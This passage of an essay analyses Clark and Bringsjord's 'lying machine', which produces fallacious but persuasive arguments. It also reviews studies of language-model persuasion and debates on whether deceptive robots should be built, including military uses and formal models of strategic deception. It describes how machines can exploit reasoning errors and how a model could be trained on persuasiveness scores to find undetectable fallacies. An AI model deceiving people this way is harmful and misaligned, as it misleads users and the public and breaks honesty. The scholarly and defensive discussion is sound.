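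Clark and Bringsjord report people's answers, their confidence and their agreement with the arguments, all of which concern the problem at hand. Somebody who endorses a fallacy while grading it may drop the conclusion an hour later, or may never have believed it beyond what the task required. The experiments therefore show what people judged at that moment to follow from the given statements, but not whether they formed a lasting belief.

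The grading task in the first experiment may have made people more careful than usual, since graders are supposed to look for mistakes and most readers of a news article or an advertisement don't. The pretext also led people to think they were assessing other people's reasoning, so they had no reason to consider whether to trust a computer. Clark showed that people accepted the machine's arguments, but this doesn't establish whether they would have believed the machine if they had known what it was.

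The experiments also left two of the ideas from 2008 untested. The first was the plan to tailor arguments to each person's reasoning, but the experiments sorted problems by what mental models theory predicts for people in general. The second was Clark and Bringsjord's suggestion, against Plato, that illusory arguments might persuade experts as easily as the ignorant. Neither experiment compared people with and without training in logic.

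### Later experiments with language models

Researchers studying language models have mostly tested whether the models can change people's minds, and have paid less attention to whether their arguments are valid. Jones and Bergen distinguish rational persuasion, which appeals openly to reason and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. They count deception as a kind of manipulation that works by producing false beliefs. The lying machine's fallacies fit that definition of deception, but they look like rational persuasion because the reader can inspect every premise and most of the steps, while the fact that one step is invalid stays hidden.

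These categories would be difficult to separate in most persuasion experiments. Jones and Bergen expect that a person or an AI system told to change somebody's opinion will mix rational and manipulative strategies, and they doubt that the line between the two is always clear. An argument may contain only true facts and still mislead because it leaves out inconvenient ones. So when a chatbot changes people's minds, we can't tell from the result alone whether they responded to good evidence, a fallacy, flattery or the sheer amount of material.

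Francesco Salvi and colleagues' debate experiment, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in May 2025, tests persuasion in this general sense. According to Slashdot's *AI is More Persuasive Than People in Online Debates*, chatbots were more persuasive than human debaters, especially when they could tailor their arguments using information about their opponents. Unlike Clark's experiments, this one tests whether a machine can persuade people on questions about which they may already have an opinion. It is also relevant to the old plan to tailor the lying machine's arguments to individuals, though Jones and Bergen cite some other studies that found only a limited advantage in adapting messages to their recipients.

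The research on conspiracy theories that Jones and Bergen discuss is almost the reverse of Clark's. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that conversations with language models effectively reduced people's belief in such theories. They attributed this partly to the models' knowledge of obscure versions of each theory and of the usual counterarguments. Clark's lying machine instead leads people into false beliefs, and it needs no outside knowledge to do so.

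Danry and colleagues' experiment with deceptive explanations comes closest to Clark's question. Language models generated explanations of why news headlines were true or false. People found logically invalid explanations less credible, which reduced the effect of the deception. This seems at first to contradict Clark, whose subjects accepted invalid arguments most of the time.

The two results are probably compatible, because the invalid arguments were of different kinds. In Danry and colleagues' study, an explanation was invalid when the reason it gave did not support the verdict on the headline, and readers can often notice that a reason is irrelevant. Clark's machine selects invalid steps that people are unlikely to notice. People generally rejected Clark's own hand-written arguments, which were also invalid. Invalidity therefore seems to make an argument less persuasive when people can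 see it, and the lying machine's advantage seems to be its ability to find invalid steps that people miss.

A language model might find such cases without any theory of reasoning. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that language models' judgements of how persuasive an argument is correlate fairly well with people's. A developer could use these judgements as inexpensive feedback to train a model to produce whatever scores highly. Unlike Clark's program, such a model would not be limited to illusions that mental models theory already predicts. It would also be harder to study, because nobody would know in advance which of its arguments were fallacious or why they persuaded people.

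A good successor to Clark's experiments would borrow from both lines of research. One system could write a valid and a fallacious argument about the same disputed topic, in the same style and at the same length, and experts in logic could check which one was valid. Some readers would see one argument, some both, and some only the conclusion. If the researchers also measured readers' opinions beforehand and again several weeks later, they could learn how much of the effect comes from the fallacy and whether any of it lasts.

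## The ethical argument: should deceptive robots be built?

Clark and Bringsjord left the ethics aside when they proposed persuasive machines in 2008. Bringsjord and Clark (2012), in *Red-Pill Robots Only, Please*, took a position using an image from the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep most of humanity in small containers and feed them the illusion of an ordinary life. A rebel leader offers the hero a choice between a blue pill that will return him to the illusion and a red pill that will show him the truth. He takes the red one, but another character, Cypher, finds the truth so grim that he betrays his friends for a rich and important life back inside the illusion.

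A blue-pill robot is built to deceive, perhaps for good ends, and a red-pill robot is built "to do no violence to truth". Bringsjord and Clark grant that some people choose the blue pill, but they consider it an exceedingly bad path for robotics, now and in the future, and conclude that we should avoid "the production of blue-pill robots via engineering as we know it". Their position is stricter than a rule against harmful deception, because they reject blue-pill robots even when the builder means well and the user is willing to be deceived.

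The definitions support that conclusion only with a further premise about value, engineering, or both. The value premise, which Cypher would reject, would be that false beliefs are bad for people even when the beliefs make them happy, or at least that the happiness seldom makes up for the harm. The engineering premise would be that nobody can use present methods to build a robot that deceives only when deception is justified.

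The words "engineering as we know it" suggest that the conclusion depends partly on the engineering premise. That would fit an older concern. *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* (Bringsjord, 2006) asked how we can ensure that robots always behave ethically, and how we can know this ahead of time through reasons stated in clear English. An engineer who could prove in advance that a robot would lie only to kidnappers would not be practising engineering as we know it, so the conclusion doesn't rule out that robot. But if truth matters so much that good ends never excuse deceiving people, better engineering shouldn't help, and the qualifier is unnecessary. The qualifier also leaves open what to do about a robot that learns to deceive without being engineered to.

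### Lies for the good of the person deceived

The obvious challenge is that some lies help the person who hears them. Technology and Society's *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (2018) asks whether people might accept false statements from a robot assistant for their own good. Kant held that lying is fundamentally wrong, but a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, might welcome a lie that calms a panicking person during a rescue or helps in caring for a patient with dementia. The paper does not conclude that such cases justify building robots that can deceive.

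That gap matters because Bringsjord and Clark's conclusion is about what to build. A human rescuer lies once, in a situation she can see, whereas a robot keeps its ability to lie in every situation it enters, even when it misjudges who is panicking or what would calm them.

Will Bridewell, a computer scientist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, and Alistair Isaac, who teaches philosophy of mind at the University of Edinburgh, think robots need to be able to deceive. They made the case in a 2017 book chapter, "White Lies and Silver Tongues", and discussed it with Gizmodo. Isaac's example is a murderer who demands that a robot tell him where his intended victim is. A robot that can lie could send him the wrong way, whereas an honest one could at best stay silent. Bridewell adds that a truthful robot isn't necessarily a good one. Ash, the android in *Alien*, doesn't lie to the crew about their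 mission, but it withholds information from them and follows orders that treat them as expendable.

It is hard to deny that the robot should lie to the murderer, but the example is a weaker reason to build lying robots than it looks. The lie works only if the murderer believes what robots tell him, and he'll have less reason to believe them once people know that robots lie to anyone they judge dangerous. Everyone else will also have less reason to believe robots, including frightened people who need to be convinced that a rescue robot is telling them the truth.

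Bridewell says that a robot would need to represent other people's beliefs and goals, represent ulterior motives, and weigh those motives against standing norms such as "be truthful" or "be polite" in order to deceive. The lying machine has a model of its audience and a goal of persuasion, but no norm of honesty for that goal to override. So Isaac and Bridewell could defend deceptive robots and still object to Clark's program, because nothing in its design requires a justification for deceiving anyone.

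Their argument about the listener is weaker. Bridewell says that nobody forces us to believe what we are told, because we evaluate a statement by its source, context and content. Clark's subjects evaluated the content and still tended to prefer the machine's fallacies to valid arguments. A robot that exploits errors in people's reasoning misleads them through their own evaluation of what it says.

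Much of their case concerns everyday tact, such as praising a colleague's haircut or showing interest in a team because a friend supports it. Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* attributes to them the view that a speaker deceives by violating the standing norms of a conversation for an ulterior purpose. In one of their examples, a friend asks what you thought of his poem, and you reply that he must have put a lot of work into it. The reply dodges the question but stays within what people expect of such conversations.

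This makes tact a poor argument for blue-pill robots. A robot could give the same answer about the poem without saying anything false. Clark's own theory of lying would also excuse some outright flattery, because he holds that a lie breaks a conventional promise of sincerity, which ritual compliments may not carry. But a compliment from a robot that praises everybody's poems is worth very little. If its designers make the praise seem selective so that people will value it, they are again engineering a false belief.

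### Robots that seem to feel

In the same journal issue as Bringsjord and Clark's article, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh defended robots that display emotions. His *Are emotional robots deceptive?* divides the charge of deception into three claims: that these robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are not real, and that they pretend to be a kind of entity they are not.

Coeckelbergh replies that present robots cannot intend anything, since intention requires consciousness, and that their designers usually just want people to interact with them naturally. He grants that the robots' emotions are artificial, but doubts that this matters to someone who enjoys the exchange. People also respond emotionally to film characters. He argues that the demand that emotions express a true inner self is a fairly recent Romantic idea, and that we can't assume even people's emotions do this.

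The critics Robert and Linda Sparrow hold that we have a duty to see the world as it is. Coeckelbergh answers the objection about pretence by questioning whether we can separate the world as it is from the world as it appears to us. A robot may appear as a machine in the laboratory and as a companion at home, and he sees no obvious reason to give the laboratory priority. He adds that philosophers who tell contented owners their experience is an illusion are at least as paternalistic as people who give robots to the elderly for their own good.

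But some beliefs about a companion robot can be tested. Whether the robot is recording its owner, or will call for help if she falls, does not depend on where she meets it. An owner who believes her robot worries about her may rely on it for things that only someone who worried would do. Films are a poor comparison because viewers normally understand that nobody is claiming the story is true. Some people with dementia may not be able to keep this in mind when they are with a robot.

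Coeckelbergh's disagreement with Bringsjord and Clark is narrower than it first seems, because he expressly sets aside robots built to deceive. He advises designers who want people's trust to avoid robots that provoke the charge of deception. *Why Collaborative Robots Must Be Social (and even Emotional) Actors* poses a harder challenge to the red-pill position. It accepts that designers could in theory use social signals while constantly reminding people that the robot is an artificial agent, but argues that in practice they can't avoid deceptive cues.

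If that is right, many useful robots are neither blue-pill nor red-pill. Suppose a robot smiles to show that it has understood an instruction. Its designers did not engineer it to deceive, but they know some people will think it is pleased. The definitions alone would let Bringsjord and Clark either call the false belief a side effect and permit the robot, or insist that it does violence to truth and give up a good deal of social robotics.

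The philosopher John Danaher offers a way to sort these cases by what the robot misleads people about.

| Danaher's term | What people get wrong | Example | Danaher's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| External state deception | Something in the world outside the robot | A medical robot misleads a patient about her health to sell treatment | The rules for people apply |
| Superficial state deception | An ability or inner state that the robot appears to have but lacks | A robot appears to care about its owner | Usually not deception at all |
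| Hidden state deception | An ability or inner state that the robot has but conceals | A robot looks away while a hidden camera records | The most worrying, and often a betrayal |

The lying machine practises external state deception, which means it misleads people about the world. Danaher considers this kind of deception practically important but philosophically ordinary, because he thinks a robot should be allowed to do it only where a person would be.

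He is relaxed about robots that appear to have feelings because he accepts what he calls ethical behaviourism, the view that behaviour is the best evidence we have of anybody's inner states and so should guide how we treat robots too. The behaviour has to be rich and consistent to count as evidence. Painted eyes don't show that a robot can see, and a robot that is affectionate one day and works against its owner the next is not a friend.

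Even rich and consistent behaviour is weaker evidence when somebody has arranged it to make an impression. A dog's whimper is useful evidence partly because nobody adjusted it until listeners felt sorry for the dog. If a company adjusts a robot's expressions until customers feel loved, the expressions are evidence of the company's methods and may reveal little about the robot. Danaher himself raises a similar concern with his "Cyrano de Bergerac question". Cyrano writes love letters for another man to send, and Danaher wants us to ask whose motives a robot's signals serve.

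Danaher's argument about betrayal draws on Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as a purchase, and thick ones, such as friendship, which rest on a shared history and carry duties of loyalty. Danaher thinks robots sold as companions can enter thick relations with their owners. A hidden camera in such a robot is then a betrayal as well as an invasion of privacy, which makes it harder to excuse by appeal to the greater good. The manufacturer is outside the relationship and cannot claim the robot's loyalty.

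This strongly supports Bringsjord and Clark's case against some blue-pill robots, but loyalty can also require deception. Danaher expects people to want a companion robot to mislead outsiders on their behalf, as a father might cover for a son who has vandalised something. A rule against betrayal would protect the owner but not the neighbours, whereas a red-pill robot would tell the neighbours the truth or say nothing.

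Public opinion doesn't fully match either view. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) describes a study in which almost 500 people judged three cases of robot deception. They accepted a lie about the outside world that spared somebody pain, which the red-pill position would forbid, but rejected lies about the robot's own capabilities. According to QUT, only 27.1% thought it was acceptable for a factory robot to complain that it would be sore the next day. Danaher would classify that complaint as superficial deception, the kind he worries about least. As he says of similar research, such results describe people's attitudes but don't establish what those attitudes should be.

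### War, espionage and the lying machine itself

In November 2015 Clark, Bringsjord and Paul Bello were discussing deceptive machines in a quite different tone. *The 2015 AAAI Fall Symposium Series Reports* (Ahmed, Bello and colleagues, 2016) includes their account of a symposium on Deceptive and Counter-Deceptive Machines, whose proceedings they edited. Participants "appeared to be unanimous" that at least some forms of deception are permissible and even desirable in adversarial settings such as war and espionage. The three infer that engineering deceptive machines would "presumably be an attractive objective", and that success could give the United States and its allies very valuable technology.

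Taken literally, this conflicts with the 2012 position. A robot that feeds false information to an enemy is engineered to deceive for what its makers consider a good end, which makes it what Bringsjord and Clark call a blue-pill robot. The symposium participants agreed about deception in general, and reporting their view need not commit the writers to it. But the writers themselves infer that deceptive machines are attractive because deception can be permissible, and they mention no reason to avoid building them.

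One could reconcile the two by limiting the red-pill rule to people who are entitled to trust the robot. Clark's theory of lying provides a principle for this limit. Opposing armies don't promise each other sincerity about where they will attack, so a feint doesn't violate a convention, while a false surrender does. This reading would allow a decoy tank and rule out a companion robot that flatters its owner into buying things. But the exception answers only the premise about value. If the problem with blue-pill robots is that engineers can't guarantee whom the robots will deceive, a battlefield is a bad place to relax the rule.

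The symposium's closing panel debated whether a machine can deceive at all. A new US Department of Defense manual on the law of war treated autonomous systems as mere weapons, which cannot have obligations. If deception requires violating a norm, and only something with obligations can violate one, then only people deceive. Even if this argument were sound, it would not justify building blue-pill robots, because the 2012 objection applies to the engineers who build them. Respondents in the study of robot lies took a similar view of responsibility. According to QUT, 80.1% also blamed the owner or the programmer when a cleaning robot concealed that it was filming.

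Clark's program raises the question of whether the research is consistent with the 2012 conclusion. A misleading argument does the same damage whether it comes from software or a robot, so the fact that the program is only software is a weak justification. A better one is that "production" means putting such machines to use. Clark tried his on volunteers with innocuous puzzles, and studying how a machine can mislead people may help others to protect them. But he also published the design in a dissertation that he calls a blueprint, which propagandists could use as easily as defenders. The research is consistent with the 2012 conclusion if it contributes enough to defence to justify that risk, so the defences Clark and Bringsjord propose are important to their own case.

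### Formal models of deception

John Licato, who has written many papers with Bringsjord, has studied deception using the kind of logic the RAIR Lab favours. In *Robotic Misdirection, For Good Causes*, Fowler, Thieme and Licato model "strategic deception", a form they regard as potentially positive. They use the Cognitive Event Calculus, a formal language for reasoning about events and what agents believe.

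If a robot deceives according to explicit rules, its designers may be able to prove that it will deceive only when it believes certain conditions hold, but they cannot prove by logic alone that this belief is true. Even with flawless rules, the robot may mistake a confused visitor for a kidnapper.

Leaving deception out of the design may not be enough either. In a 2018 chapter, "Are Autonomous-and-Creative Machines Intrinsically Untrustworthy?", Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu argued that machines that are both autonomous and creative are untrustworthy by nature. The idea has some intuitive force, because an autonomous machine chooses its own actions and a creative one finds means its users did not foresee, which might include misleading them.

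The weak point in any such argument is the step from surprising behaviour to untrustworthy behaviour. A chess program finds moves its owner would never have considered, but she can still trust it to try to win. Creativity threatens trust when a machine's goals differ from its user's, or when the machine is free to deceive the user to reach a goal they share. So the argument gives makers of red-pill robots a reason to build in a constraint against deception, but it is less convincing as proof that no such constraint could work.

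### Teaching logic and checking arguments

By 2024 Clark and Bringsjord expected states and other groups to build artificial sophists even if advised against it, because the advantages are too great to ignore. In *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* they therefore focus on protecting the audience. They want students to learn formal logic from elementary school through university, and engineers to build "logical machines" that check the arguments people encounter.

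Clark and Bringsjord could not find a selective, English-speaking research university that already requires every student to take a separate course in formal logic. Clark's experiments also did not settle whether people trained in logic resist the machine's arguments better than others do. Clark and Bringsjord doubt that people can check arguments unaided, at least continuously and across many subjects, so they hope mostly for help from machines.

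A logical machine would parse an argument, test each step against the rules of a formal logic, warn people about invalid steps and repair them where possible. It could easily find the counterexample to the argument about Cindy's mask if given that argument as formulas. The RAIR Lab's *Publication List* includes related work, such as a 2021 paper on "Automated Argument Adjudication" and a 2022 paper on explaining formal proofs in ordinary language.

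Somebody first has to translate the English into formulas. The Cindy argument is invalid on the textbook reading of "if" but valid on the suppositional theory, so two checkers with faultless logic could return opposite verdicts on the same English paragraph. Language models can help with translation, and proof-checking software can test the result. But the software confirms only that the conclusion follows from the formulas, not that the formulas express what the speaker meant or what the audience understood.

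Valid arguments can also mislead people. The argument that convinces Tom the library is closed passes the validity test because its only fault is a false premise. A sales pitch also passes if it reasons correctly from true statements but omits a fact that would have changed the buyer's mind. The test doesn't apply to a photograph of a crying child, because the photograph contains no inference to check.

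Many honest arguments would also fail the test. A doctor who infers an infection from a fever and a cough has a good reason for her conclusion, though the symptoms don't guarantee it. If a checker flagged every step short of proof, people would soon ignore it. Engineers could use the predictions of human error from Clark's program to reserve warnings for the invalid steps that readers are most likely to accept.

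Automatic repair could also help propagandists. The simplest way to fix the Cindy argument is to replace "at least one of these statements is true" with "both are true". The argument is then valid, but its soundness depends on whether recovery and vaccination each make a person safe, a medical question that logic cannot answer. A propagandist could submit a fallacy, accept the correction and circulate the new version with a truthful label saying that a machine had checked its logic.
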